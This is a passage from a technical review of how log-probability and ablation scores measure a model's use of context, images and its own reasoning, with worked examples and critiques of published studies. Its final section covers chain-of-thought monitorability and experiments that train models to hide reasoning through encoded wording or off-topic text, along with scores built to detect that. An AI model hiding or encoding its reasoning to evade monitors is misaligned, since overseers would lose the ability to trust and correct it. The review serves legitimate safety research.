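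Trinh and colleagues give the example of a documentation page saying that the command df.append() works in version 1 of pandas, a programming library. The page supports an answer about the command, but a model that learned this fact in training would give nearly the same answer without the page.

To study the effect under controlled conditions, the researchers compared open models with copies fine-tuned on a collection of cybersecurity texts. Each question in WMDP-Cyber++ had six passages, three from the fine-tuning texts and three from texts that the model hadn't trained on. The researchers used GPT-4o to pick relevant passages from both collections and join them into one readable document. They then scored the passages with ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley.

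Scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, which all depend on the response's log-probability, fell after fine-tuning. We should expect this if the model now needs the passages less. TokenShapley's scores, which are computed from the model's internal representations, changed only slightly.

The order of the passages also changed. Trinh and colleagues measured the agreement between the two models' rankings with rank-biased overlap, which is 1 when the rankings are identical. With their settings, half of the score depends on whether the top passage is the same, a quarter on the overlap between the top two, and so on.

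| Method | Agreement before and after fine-tuning, LLaMA 3 8B |
|---|---|
| TokenShapley | 0.43 |
| ContextCite | 0.42 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 |

Agreement across the study's three models ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, which is very low because two random rankings of six passages would have an average agreement of about 0.32. The researchers conclude that the rankings depend on what the model knows as well as on the context. That is probably true, but agreement this close to chance could also mean that the rankings were already unstable. If several passages support the same answer, their scores may be so close that any change to the model reorders them. Fine-tuning a third copy of the model on unrelated text would show how much of the change comes from the added knowledge.

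They also tested whether the scores can show where a passage's information came from. They selected questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly without context and the original model got wrong. For each passage, a low score was labelled "already in the weights" and a high score "learned from the context". Accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The best result was 52%, for TokenShapley on LLaMA 3 8B.

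This result is less surprising given that the fine-tuned model could answer all of these questions without any context, so even a passage it had never trained on might add little. A removal score depends on whether the model can produce the response without the passage, and it may be able to do so whether or not it trained on that passage. Even a perfect measurement of the effect of removal could therefore fail this test.

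### Whether such a low score is wrong

Cohen-Wang's team and Trinh's team disagree about what the score should be when the model already knows a fact. In the ContextCite paper, Cohen-Wang's team says that if a model draws a statement from its training, a method should not attribute the statement to any part of the context, so the low score is correct. Trinh's team wants a passage that supports the right answer to get a high score whether or not the model already knows the fact. They distinguish what a passage's text contributes from what the knowledge in it contributes.

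A score near zero can correctly indicate that a passage did little to make the response more likely for this model. It is a mistake to conclude from this that the passage is irrelevant and remove it from the citations that a reader needs to check the answer. Whether a passage supports an answer depends on what the passage and the answer say, so one can judge it without running the model that wrote the answer.

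A low score also doesn't show that the model answered from memory. The model may have read the fact in the document even though it could also have recalled it. As in the example with two identical documents, either source would have been enough, but here the researcher can remove only the document.

Researchers should therefore score the response with the whole context removed before interpreting the scores of individual passages. If the response is still very likely, low scores for the passages are almost no evidence of whether the model used them. A researcher who needs to know whether the model can use a document should test it on facts it can't have learned, such as invented names or events after its training. Changing a known fact in the document shows whether the model follows the document or what it learned in training when the two disagree, but the model may behave differently when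 they agree.

### Information in the response's earlier words

Suppose a model describes a photograph and writes "a red bus", then mentions the bus again two sentences later. It can predict the second "bus" from its own earlier text. The run without the photograph has that text too, because both runs score the same fixed response. The gap for the second "bus" is therefore close to zero, even though the word is there because of the photograph.

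Scores should therefore fall over the course of a response even if the model uses the image well. Jian, Wu and colleagues (2025) found such a fall in *Look Again, Think Slowly*. They let models reason about questions from MMMU, a benchmark covering many academic subjects, then removed the visual tokens partway through and computed the Hellinger distance between the next-token distributions with and without them. The distance fell sharply as responses got longer. Attention to the image also fell, to 20–30% of its initial level after roughly 300 tokens. The researchers concluded that the models neglect the image and rarely go back to it to check their reasoning.

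Other results support this interpretation. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025), showing the image again at regular intervals during reasoning improved accuracy by around 1.5% over ordinary reasoning. *Remember-R1* (2026) reports that attention to the image falls further in incorrect responses than in correct ones. Neglecting the image may cause the errors, but harder questions may also lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes.

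Jian and colleagues also trained a model, Reflection-V, to keep attending to the image. It outperformed its base model on every benchmark they report, but most of the gain came from new training examples in which the reasoning repeatedly refers back to the image. Leaving out the reward for attention lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by only 0.8 to 1.8 points.

A low score for an image may instead mean that the model used the image early, wrote down what it needed and then relied on that text. *Seen, Said, or Forgotten?* (2026) tested this with 80 images that each contained two facts, only one of which the model had stated earlier in the conversation. The researchers measured how strongly the model later preferred the correct answer to a wrong one. When the image was removed, having the fact already stated in the text raised this margin by 3.87. It also reduced the benefit of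 having the image by 2.22, and this reduction appeared for 79 of the 80 images.

Models do seem to take notes of this kind. *VLMs Read Aloud* (2026) found that, on questions about text inside images, 87 to 88% of the reasoning by two models repeated at least six consecutive words of that text. The models got worse at using the text when they were made to skip the reasoning. *Do VLMs Need to Keep Looking at Long Videos?* (2026) concludes that looking at a long video again adds little once the model has written down the evidence it needs, but the notes replace the video only for the facts they contain.

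A falling curve fits both explanations, because an average over all tokens at a given position mixes repeated facts with new ones. Comparing the first mention of each visual detail with later mentions would be more informative. If the score is high at first mentions and low at later ones, the model is probably relying on the text it has already written. If the score is low even at first mentions, the model is more likely to be neglecting the image or guessing.

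A model that relies on its own earlier description of an image can repeat errors in that description. If it wrote "a red bus" and the bus is orange, it will repeat the mistake, and the low score correctly shows that the model is no longer using the image to correct the error. So Jian and colleagues may be right that models should check the image more often, even if the falling score doesn't show that the models ignored the image.

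### Direct and total effect

The direct effect of an input on a token is its effect with the response's earlier tokens held fixed. The total effect also includes the input's influence through those earlier tokens. The log-probability gap of a token in a fixed response therefore measures the direct effect.

To get the total effect on a final answer *a*, let *m* be any text that the model might write before it, with *x*, *c* and *c̃* again standing for the question, the input and its corruption. Each run now writes its own text, so

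$$\text{total effect} = \log \sum_m p(m \mid x, c)\,p(a \mid x, c, m) - \log \sum_m p(m \mid x, \tilde{c})\,p(a \mid x, \tilde{c}, m)$$

Suppose a model first describes a photograph of a bus and then names the vehicle. These are invented probabilities that its final answer is "bus":

| Earlier description | With photograph | Without photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Names a bus | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Names something else | 0.10 | 0.01 |

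If the description already names a bus, removing the photograph lowers the probability of answering "bus" from 0.98 to 0.96, a drop of only 0.02 nats in log-probability. If the description doesn't name a bus, the probability falls from 0.10 to 0.01. But the photograph can also affect what the description says. If the model writes a new description in each run, and names a bus in 95% of descriptions with the photograph and 5% without it, the probability of answering "bus" is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.936 with the photograph and 0.05 × 0.96 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.058 without it. The total effect is 2.79 nats, more than a hundred times the direct effect of 0.02 nats.

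The sum over all possible texts has too many terms to compute. Researchers can estimate it by regenerating the response many times with and without the input and counting how often each answer appears. This is slower than scoring because the model has to generate every token. The counts are also noisy. With 100 responses per condition, a frequency near one half has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The researcher also has to decide which answers count as the same, and the model may refuse to answer when the picture is missing.

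Scoring the whole fixed response, instead of only the answer, takes less compute. The photograph's influence then appears at the first "bus", where the gap in this example is log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94 nats. However, the sum of the gaps is the effect on this exact wording, which isn't the same as the total effect on the answer, because the model could also reach that answer with other wordings.

### Comparing the image with the earlier words

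In *Who Drives the Probability Game of VLMs?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the tokens of a response depend on the image, the question and the response's earlier words. They held fixed the responses that Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct had written to questions about images and removed one of these sources at a time.

| Removed | Average token probability | Responses whose probability fell |
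|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.717 | – |
| Image | 0.654 | 73% |
| Question | 0.438 | 99% |
| Earlier words of the response | 0.032 | 100% |

The small drop from removing the image fits the red bus example, since the earlier words still contained whatever the model had written about the image. The large drop from removing the earlier words is harder to interpret. Without them, the model has to predict a token from the middle of a sentence as if it were the start of the response, and much of the drop must therefore come from losing information about grammar and position.

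Xiao and colleagues also computed a "drive" for each source at each position. They found that the visual drive tends to fall over the course of a response, while the prefix drive, which is meant to capture the influence of the earlier words, rises. But the prefix drive divides the probability of one token by the probability of the entire response so far, computed without the image or question, so it grows automatically with length. If every token had a probability of one half regardless of what came before it, the earlier words would have no influence, yet the prefix drive would be 9 bits at the tenth token and 99 bits at the hundredth. Its rise is therefore weak evidence that models rely increasingly on their own text.

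They checked the drives for the question and the earlier words with randomised interventions on 50 responses. To test the question, they kept it fixed and paired it with 100 randomly chosen images. To test the earlier words, they kept those fixed and varied both the image and the question. They then compared the results with each drive and with a simpler score that doesn't correct for images and questions usually belonging together. For the question, the average error was 7.82 bits with the simpler score and 5.43 bits with the drive. For the earlier words, it was 3.66 bits with the simpler score and 2.02 bits with the drive. These are reductions of about 31% and 45%, although the paper gives 34.8% and 47.1%.

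The experiment shows that the drives approximate an average over random contexts better than the simpler score does, partly because the drives are averages over 20 contexts. The experiment didn't test the visual drive, and all the responses stayed fixed, so it doesn't measure the total effect of the image.

A further test shows that the level of a score can mislead even when the score carries information. The researchers compared 58 answers that followed the picture with 112 that followed the model's prior expectations. When one answer was drawn at random from each group, the visual drive was higher for the one that followed the picture about 75% of the time. But the visual drive averaged −5.63 bits in the first group and −7.84 bits in the second, so anyone who took a negative score as proof that the model had ignored the picture would have misjudged many answers that followed it.

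### Compensation inside the network

Similar effects occur when researchers remove parts of the network itself. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter language model on prompts about facts, such as which sport a certain player plays. They replaced the output of one attention layer, a part of the network that moves information between tokens, with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer often contributed more to the correct answer than before, and other late layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so the drop after ablation greatly understated what the layer had contributed in the intact model.

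This result applies to inputs only by analogy. When researchers ablate an internal layer, the prompt is still complete, and later layers can get the same information through other connections. If they delete a document instead, the model can compensate only if the missing information is also in the rest of the prompt, the weights or the response's earlier words, or can be inferred from them.

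## When a high score does not show use of the evidence

A large gap shows that corrupting the input made the response less likely. This can happen even if the model never used the relevant evidence, or used it incorrectly. The output may vary between identical runs, the model may react to pixel details people can't see, or damage to any part of the picture may disrupt its predictions. A model can also rely on the right part of a picture and still give an answer that the picture doesn't support. An extra comparison can expose each of these problems.

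| Possible cause of a high score | Comparison | Result that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Run the same input twice | The repeat differs about as much as the ablated run |
| Sensitivity to tiny pixel changes | Add noise too faint to see | Faint noise has nearly the same effect as heavy corruption |
| General disturbance from damage | Cover an equal area elsewhere in the picture | Covering an irrelevant area has a similar effect |
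| A reaction to any real picture | Swap in another picture of the same kind | The output hardly changes |
| Evidence that is misread or insufficient | Use questions whose correct treatment is known | Bad answers score as high as good ones |

### Running the same input twice

The simplest check is to repeat the full run. De Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues used it in *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control* (2026) to test vision-language models as drivers. They gave five hosted models 144 frames from a driving simulator and asked for an action, such as slowing down or moving left. They then replaced each frame with a plain grey image and recorded how often the action changed.

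One model, Kimi-K3, changed its action on 77% of the frames, which looks like strong reliance on the picture. But when the researchers sent the identical frame again, the model repeated its own action only 21% of the time. This happened at temperature 0, a setting that is supposed to remove random sampling. The researchers call the rate at which a model disagrees with itself the noise floor, and subtract it from the apparent dependence:

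$$0.771 - 0.792 = -0.021$$

The grey image changed the model's action no more often than showing the model the same frame again did. The researchers ran the experiment twice, thirty minutes apart, and the adjusted value for this model was 0.160 in the first run and −0.021 in the second.

An adjusted value near zero doesn't prove that a model ignores the picture. A model could pick evenly among five actions whenever it receives a real frame and always slow down when it receives a grey one. It would then repeat its action for a real frame 20% of the time, and its action for a real frame would match its action for the grey image 20% of the time too. The adjusted value would be zero even though the grey image changed the model's behaviour. Kimi-K3 may be such a case, because a test of how often it chose each action under each image condition found a clear difference (p < 0.0001). De Curtò and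 colleagues classify it as a random policy with respect to the picture, which may go too far. It is safer to conclude that one sampled action per frame is too noisy to measure this model's dependence on the picture.

Log-probabilities avoid most of the problem. Both runs score the same fixed response, so there is no sampling, and in the imagined example the probability of slowing down would visibly rise from 0.20 to 1. Three sources of variation remain:

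- Computers round numbers as they add them up, and the order of the additions can depend on what else the server is processing. Identical inputs can therefore get slightly different log-probabilities. Scoring the same input twice shows how large this effect is.
- Random masks and noise patterns differ from one draw to the next.
- The model might have written a different response. This matters if the claim is about how the model usually behaves, in which case the researcher should score several sampled responses.

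Rounding errors are usually tiny, but they affect some measures more than others. In the log-probability gap, positive and negative errors tend to cancel out. KL divergence and its single-token estimate can't go below zero, so their errors add up. If the difference between two log-probabilities has a random error of 0.02 nats, the single-token estimate averages about 0.0002 nats on tokens that don't depend on the image. Over 2,000 tokens this comes to 0.4 nats, which someone could mistake for a real effect. The noise floor therefore has to use the same formula and number of tokens as the score.

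### Tokens that react to invisible noise

A stricter check also tests the effect of a very slight change to the picture. *PRPO* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores every token twice, each time using the KL divergence between the full run and a run with an altered picture. For the first score, *S*, the picture is heavily masked. For the second, *S′*, it has noise too faint for a person to notice. Faint noise doesn't change what the picture shows, so a token that depends on stable visual evidence should have a high *S* and a low *S′*.

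They applied this to solutions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote for MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams. Most tokens hardly reacted to either change. A narrow group reacted to the mask and not to the noise. But there was also a group, which the researchers describe as substantial, that reacted strongly to both. They call these tokens brittle, and combine the two scores so as to give them less weight:

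$$\mathrm{RVD} = S \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(1 - \frac{S'}{S + \eta}\right)$$

RVD stands for robust visual dependency. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and η is a constant that keeps the division stable when *S* is close to zero. The scores below are invented, and η is set to 0.01.

| Token | *S* | *S′* | RVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Since", which hardly reacts to either change | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
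| "15", brittle | 1.20 | 1.10 | 0.11 |
| "25", stable | 1.20 | 0.05 | 1.15 |
| "20", with a very high *S* and half as high an *S′* | 3.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

"15" and "25" depend equally on the picture if judged by *S* alone, but their RVD values differ by a factor of ten. The last row shows a limitation of the formula. When η is small, RVD is roughly *S* minus *S′*, so a token that is highly sensitive to invisible noise can still outrank a stable one if its *S* is high enough.

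The result also depends on how faint the noise is. Li and colleagues show that for small amounts of noise,

$$S' \approx \tfrac12\, \delta^\top F\, \delta$$

where δ is the noise added to the pixels and *F*, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sharply the prediction changes with them. Because δ appears twice, doubling the noise makes *S′* about four times as large. A token with an *S* of 1.20 and an *S′* of 0.30 has an RVD of 0.90. With twice the noise, its *S′* would be about 1.20 and its RVD close to zero, although the token and the picture are the same. A researcher who calls a token brittle therefore needs to report the noise level too.

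The researchers think a brittle token may be a fragile guess that only looks grounded in the picture. But the model may instead be reading a label so small that slight noise can make a 15 look like a 16, in which case it does use the evidence, though unreliably. Enlarging the picture could distinguish these cases, because a model that reads the label should become less sensitive to noise when the label is bigger.

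A low *S′* doesn't show that the model read the picture correctly. If a model misreads 15 as 16 every time, the wrong number will look stable and get a high RVD. A low *S′* also doesn't show how much of *S* comes from the model's reaction to an unfamiliar, masked picture, because faint noise leaves the picture looking ordinary.

### Covering an equal area elsewhere

*Evidence-RL* (2026) makes a broader objection to corrupting the whole picture. A photograph contains the evidence for the answer, but also background and other eye-catching objects, and the corruption adds artefacts of its own. Corrupting everything at once changes all of these together. A large drop in probability then shows that the model is sensitive to the picture, and leaves open whether this particular answer depended on the part that supports it. (The paper describes the score in VPPO as derived from attention. In fact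 Huang and colleagues compute it by blacking out random patches across the picture, so the objection applies to it as well.)

Among the driving models, MiniCPM-V-4.5 is an extreme case. It always repeated its action when given the same frame again and always changed it when a grey image replaced the frame, so its adjusted dependence was 1.000, the highest possible. But it slowed down on 142 of the 144 real frames and stopped for every grey image, every image of random pixels and every prompt without an image. It reacted to whether there was a picture of a road, but almost never to what was on the road. Its action stayed the same 98.6% of the time when the frame was replaced with one from a different traffic scenario.

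For a question about one part of a picture, a more precise control is to cover the relevant region, then cover other regions of the same size and compare the effects. If the answer becomes equally unlikely either way, the drop comes from damage in general. *Evidence-RL* turns this comparison into a score:

$$m = \tanh\!\left(\frac{s_{\text{ev}} - \bar{s}}{\sigma + \epsilon}\right)$$

Here *s*<sub>ev</sub> is the drop in the answer's log-probability when the evidence region is covered, *s̄* and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the drops for three control regions, and ε is a small constant. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1. The method covers a region by replacing its visual tokens with the average of neighbouring ones, which avoids black boxes.

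Suppose that covering the triangle's side labels lowers the log-probability of "25" by 1.10 nats, and that covering three empty areas lowers it by 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. The drop for the labels is about eleven standard deviations above the average of the other three, so *m* is almost exactly 1. If all four drops were a hundred times smaller, *m* would be the same as long as ε was still negligible, even though covering the labels would lower the log-probability by only about 0.01 nats. Researchers should therefore report the drops along with *m*.

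The paper tests the comparison on 500 counting questions and 500 questions about whether an object is present, first with the real picture and then with a blank one.

| Question type | Picture | Mean extra drop for the evidence region, in nats | Evidence region had the larger drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Real | 1.928 | 63.4% |
| Presence | Real | 0.780 | 55.0% |
| Counting | Blank | −0.114 | 40.4% |
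| Presence | Blank | 0.070 | 44.8% |

With real pictures, covering the evidence region had about four times the average effect of covering a control region (2.566 against 0.638 nats for counting). But on more than a third of the counting questions, covering the evidence region did not have the larger effect. Some very large effects must account for much of the average, so the test is better for describing a model's behaviour over many questions than for checking one answer. The evidence regions were also imperfect, because they came from object outlines in COCO, a standard collection of annotated photographs, and nobody had checked whether the outlined object was the one that mattered for the question.

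The paper uses 50% as the chance level, but the rates for blank pictures are probably a better baseline. The paper compares each evidence region with the average of three control regions, and one control with an unusually large effect can raise that average above most single values. This could explain why the rates for blank pictures are below 50%. The effect of real pictures is somewhat larger when measured against these rates than against 50%.

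Regions of equal size may still differ in other ways. A random region might contain only sky, while the evidence region always contains an object, and covering any object may disturb a model more than covering sky. *Evidence-RL* addresses this by also covering objects of the wrong category. The average signal was 1.534 for the evidence region, 0.566 for random regions and 0.319 for the wrong objects, so the model's reaction was specific to the right kind of object.

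### What "Since" and "Therefore" might mean

A same-size mask could also settle how to interpret "Since" and "Therefore", which are among the top 40% of tokens that Huang and colleagues highlight in a geometry solution. These words may have made the cut-off with scores near zero, but suppose they scored clearly above zero.

The researchers think the logic of the proof depends on the picture, which is plausible. In one of their geometry problems, the key step is noticing from the diagram that two sides of a triangle are equal because they are radii of the same circle. A model that notices this might well begin its next sentence with "Since", while a model without the diagram might start a different argument.

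The other explanation is that removing part of the picture disturbed the model's predictions in general. At the start of a sentence, "Since", "Because" and "As" may all be acceptable, so a small disturbance can easily shift probability from one to another. Huang and colleagues note, in a comparison with another way of choosing tokens, that models tend to be uncertain at logical connectors. An unspecific disturbance should therefore have the most effect there.

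The two explanations predict different results when the researcher covers an irrelevant area. The gaps below are invented, in nats.

| Token | Relevant part of the diagram covered | Equal area elsewhere covered |
|---|---|---|
| "25" | 1.10 | 0.05 |
| "Since", if the diagram shaped the argument | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| "Since", if damage disturbed the text | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The highlighted example by itself fits both explanations, because it reports the effect of only one kind of mask.

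### Relying on a picture that cannot answer the question

Even when a model responds to exactly the right region of an image, its answer may not be justified. Suppose a photograph shows a red bus and a blue bus waiting at a stop, and someone asks which arrived first. A model that answers "the red one" may rely so heavily on the red bus that covering it would make the answer much less likely, even though the photograph doesn't show which bus arrived first.

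Kim, Song and Lim (2026), in *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability*, tested whether this matters in practice. They used InstructBLIP, a vision-language model from 2023, and questions from UNK-VQA, a dataset of altered questions and pictures. The alterations include replacing a word in the question, hiding part of the picture and swapping in a different picture. The test set contained 1,000 altered questions that still have an answer and 1,000 that don't.

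The model first answered each question. Software then located the object the question was about and filled it with the picture's average colour. The researchers rescored the same answer and recorded how much the model's confidence fell, where confidence is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. They repeated this with a random mask of the same size.

The average drop was 0.1426 with the targeted mask and 0.0258 with the random one, so the model depended on the relevant objects. But the size of the drop did not distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. When the two were compared, the answerable question had the larger drop 50.04% of the time, about the same as guessing. The result was between 48% and 53% for each of the five kinds of alteration.

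One weakness in the design is that the software found a usable region for only 54.7% of the questions. The rest kept their original picture and got a drop of zero. If the software found regions equally often for both kinds of question, both members of a pair had one only about 30% of the time. A real success rate of 60% among those pairs would then appear as roughly 53% overall. This would make a weak signal hard to detect, but a strong one should still have been visible. If the software found regions more often for one kind of question, the result could be biased in either direction.

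The score was also a drop in probability, which can't be larger than the original confidence. A log-probability gap has no such limit and might rank the questions differently. None of the methods that Kim and colleagues tried did well on the test. The best, which measured how well the question and picture matched, reached only 54.3%. InstructBLIP may therefore have little usable information about answerability, in which case no measure of its reliance on the picture would have worked. The study is still a clear example of a model whose dependence on the relevant region doesn't indicate whether it should answer.

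This is consistent with Shin's finding that wrong answers about whether an object is present tend to have lower gaps than right ones. The photograph always contains the answer to such a question, so a low gap may mean that the model failed to use that evidence. In UNK-VQA, the model may use all the available evidence and still not have enough to answer.

The driving experiment shows that a model can use one fact in a picture and get another wrong. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had an adjusted dependence of 0.583 and nearly always repeated its own action. Its choices also followed the distance to the vehicle ahead. It typically stopped at 5.0 metres, slowed down at 26.8 and moved left at 33.2. De Curtò and colleagues then mirrored the frames left to right. A model that moves left because the left lane is free should then move right. On the 50 frames where the model had chosen left, it now chose left on 24,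 slowed down on 25 and stopped on one. It never chose right for any picture in the experiment. Apparently, its choice of left depended on little more than whether the road ahead was clear.

The mirrored frames revealed this because the researchers knew how mirroring should change the correct action. A dependence score alone would not have revealed it, because the model's actions did depend on the picture.

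### Evidence that high scores do reflect the image

Despite these problems, the scores carry information about what is in a picture. *Not All Tokens See Equally* reports two tests of this with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, before using the score to weight tokens in training.

The first test used the model's solutions to MathVerse problems that require the diagram. GPT-5 received each diagram, question and solution, and listed the words that nobody could work out from the text alone. These words scored higher on average than the other words in the solutions (p < 0.001).

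For the second test, the model described 5,000 photographs from COCO. A standard program called CHAIR compared the objects in each description with human annotations of the photograph. Objects that were in the photographs had a higher average score than objects the model made up. The paper concludes that made-up objects come mainly from the language prior.

Both results are what we would expect if the score measures reliance on the image, and they would be hard to explain if it were mostly noise. But they compare averages, which can differ a lot even when the score is unreliable for individual words. Suppose one in ten image-dependent words scores 2 nats and every other word, dependent or not, scores 0.05. The image-dependent words then average 0.245 nats, nearly five times as much as the rest, yet the score fails to pick out 90% of them. The small p-value doesn't rule this out, because with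 many thousands of words even a slight difference in averages is statistically significant.

In the first test, GPT-5 also labeled the words it judged a reader would need the diagram for, while the score is meant to show which words this model took from the diagram. The paper's high scores for numbers and geometric terms don't show that the model read the diagram reliably either. Li and colleagues found that their brittle and stable tokens were largely the same words, such as digits, "angle", "triangle" and the letters that label points.

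The photograph test is closer to a test of correctness, because it uses human annotations to determine which objects are real. However, a picture can make a false word more likely. A photograph of an office desk will probably raise the probability of "keyboard" even if there is no keyboard on the desk, so a made-up object can have a high score. Scores also tend to fall over the course of a response, so if made-up objects usually appear late in a description, their position could explain part of the difference between their scores and those of real objects.

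A stronger test would compare real and made-up mentions of the same object at similar positions, such as "keyboard" in the third sentence of two descriptions, and report how often the real mention scores higher. Repeating the test with a mask of the same size over an unrelated part of the photograph would show how much of the difference comes from the object itself.

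## Scoring a model's written reasoning

The input being tested can also be the model's own chain of thought. In that case, the scored tokens are the answer tokens, and the ablated run deletes, rewords or replaces the reasoning that precedes them.

Safety researchers want this score because they hope to supervise AI systems by reading their reasoning. A monitor, often another language model, can search an agent's chain of thought for signs that the agent plans to do something harmful. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that further reinforcement learning could make the reasoning less readable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are already weakening. Even a readable chain of thought is weak evidence of how the answer arose if the model would have given the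 same answer whatever the chain contained.

### Early tests and the meaning of a low score

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) checked whether the answer changed, rather than how far its log-probability fell. They collected 100 chains of thought per question from a model with 175 billion parameters, on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, and altered them in four ways:

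- They cut the chain off after each sentence and asked for an answer.
- They replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there.
- They reworded the beginning and let the model continue.
- They replaced the whole chain with dots.

In the first test, the chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Dots didn't improve accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning did not come from the extra computation that a longer text allows. Rewording the reasoning hardly changed accuracy, which is evidence against information hidden in the phrasing.

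A model can also depend on its reasoning without gaining much accuracy from it. LogiQA, a set of logic questions, had the second-highest dependence of the eight tasks, yet reasoning raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%. The reasoning often changed the answer, but it must have corrected only slightly more answers than it made wrong.

To compare models of different sizes, Lanham's team used a measure that needs less computation: the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than a 175-billion-parameter one. They concluded that larger models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks.

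A more innocent explanation is that the larger model can do the task unaided. A model that can add 264 and 964 without writing anything down will answer 1,228 with or without the written steps, and those steps may still be an accurate account of the sum. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning produced after the model has settled on its conclusion can be faithful.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) pressed this objection in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*. They repeated the comparison with three families of open models and found a similar pattern in two of them, although dependence on the reasoning started to fall at different model sizes. They also noticed that weak models often give the same answer with and without reasoning because they favour one letter. To correct for this, they divided Lanham's measure by how often a model answering without reasoning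 picks the same letter after the options are shuffled. The corrected measure correlated strongly with accuracy (R² = 0.74), which made them doubt that it measures faithfulness at all.

Some of that correlation comes from the correction itself. With four options, a model that always writes "A" has a same-answer rate of 1 and a same-letter rate of 1, so its corrected score is 1. A model that always knows the answer also has a same-answer rate of 1, but it picks the same letter after shuffling only a quarter of the time, so its corrected score is 4. Knowing the answers therefore raises the score by lowering the same-letter rate, which is the denominator. Before the correction, R² was only 0.025. The corrected correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, but the objection doesn't depend on it, because a model that can answer without its written reasoning will show little dependence on that reasoning,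 however honest it is.

This innocent explanation is becoming more common. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model has a lower perplexity after pretraining. Some architecture changes have the same effect. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects more evidence of the link with perplexity and asks all the leading developers to publish such evidence for their own models. Training can also counter this trend by rewarding chains of thought for being informative about the output, as in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026).

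A score can fall from one generation of models to the next on the same questions even if the way the models write hasn't changed, because the newer model may be able to answer without writing out its reasoning. To keep the test informative, researchers need questions that the newest model can't answer that way. Even when this explains the lower score, it is still a concern for anyone monitoring the model's reasoning, because a model that doesn't need to write its reasoning down could leave out the part that matters.

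### Necessity, Substantivity and Paraphrasability

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, return to log-probabilities and use a different corruption for each of three faults:

| Score | What replaces the chain of thought | Fault it should detect |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Nothing, with an instruction not to reason | Post-hoc rationalisation: the model settled on the answer first |
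| Substantivity | Reasoning about an unrelated task, with the same number of tokens | Internalised reasoning: the model computes while it writes, but what it writes doesn't matter |
| Paraphrasability | The same reasoning, reworded by GPT-4o-mini | Encoded reasoning: the wording carries information beyond its ordinary meaning |

Substantivity is needed because deleting the chain removes both its content and the computation the model performs while processing its tokens. Replacing the chain with irrelevant text of equal length removes only the content.

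Let *p* be the answer's probability after the original reasoning and *q* its probability after the corruption. Necessity and Substantivity both use the formula

$$\text{score} = \frac{\log p - \log q}{-(\log p + \log q)}$$

The numerator is the log-probability gap, and the denominator keeps the score between −1 and 1. Paraphrasability has the opposite sign, so it is negative when rewording makes the answer less likely. These are the patterns that the researchers expected:

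| Type of reasoning | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Positive | Near 0 | Positive |
| Encoded | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| Internalised | Positive | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Post-hoc | Near 0 | No prediction | No prediction |

To test the scores, they trained models to have each fault. They started from OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, and used three kinds of puzzle: making a string of zeros and ones alternate with as few swaps as possible, calculating dates, and finding the largest connected area in a grid. These puzzles need written reasoning. Another open model, Qwen3-4B, solved at most 18% of each kind without it and at least 92.5% with it.

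Each model trained on 5,000 examples per puzzle. The post-hoc model received the correct answer in its prompt, before it wrote its reasoning. The internalised model learned to write reasoning about a different puzzle and then give the right answer to the one in the prompt. The encoded model learned to write correct reasoning in disguised wording. A fourth, healthy model trained on ordinary reasoning for comparison.

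As training went on, the score meant to detect each fault fell below its starting value: Necessity for the post-hoc model, Substantivity for the internalised model and Paraphrasability for the encoded model.

The signal for encoded reasoning was weak, though. It was clearest early in training and then tended to fade. In a check with different rewording methods, the encoded model's average Paraphrasability was between −0.020 and −0.048, with standard deviations of 0.043 to 0.059. An average that small can be detected over many responses, but it is almost no help in judging a single one. The signal may be weak because rewording leaves much of the encoding intact, and the test would miss an encoding that survived rewording completely.

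The other two results look stronger, but the set-up made detection easy. When the researchers removed the post-hoc model's reasoning, its prompt still contained the correct answer, so the model only had to repeat it. A model that had settled on an answer by itself would not have that answer in its prompt. The internalised model's reasoning was already about another puzzle, and Substantivity replaced it with reasoning about another puzzle, so there was little difference between the two runs. A model that computes its answer silently while writing sensible, on-topic text would be harder to detect. Off-topic text would be unfamiliar to it, and the resulting drop in likelihood could be mistaken for reliance on the content. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these corruptions may be stranger for some models than for others.

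### What the normalised score responds to

The denominator makes the score depend heavily on how confident the full run was. The following probabilities are invented.

| Probability with reasoning | Probability without | Gap in nats | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
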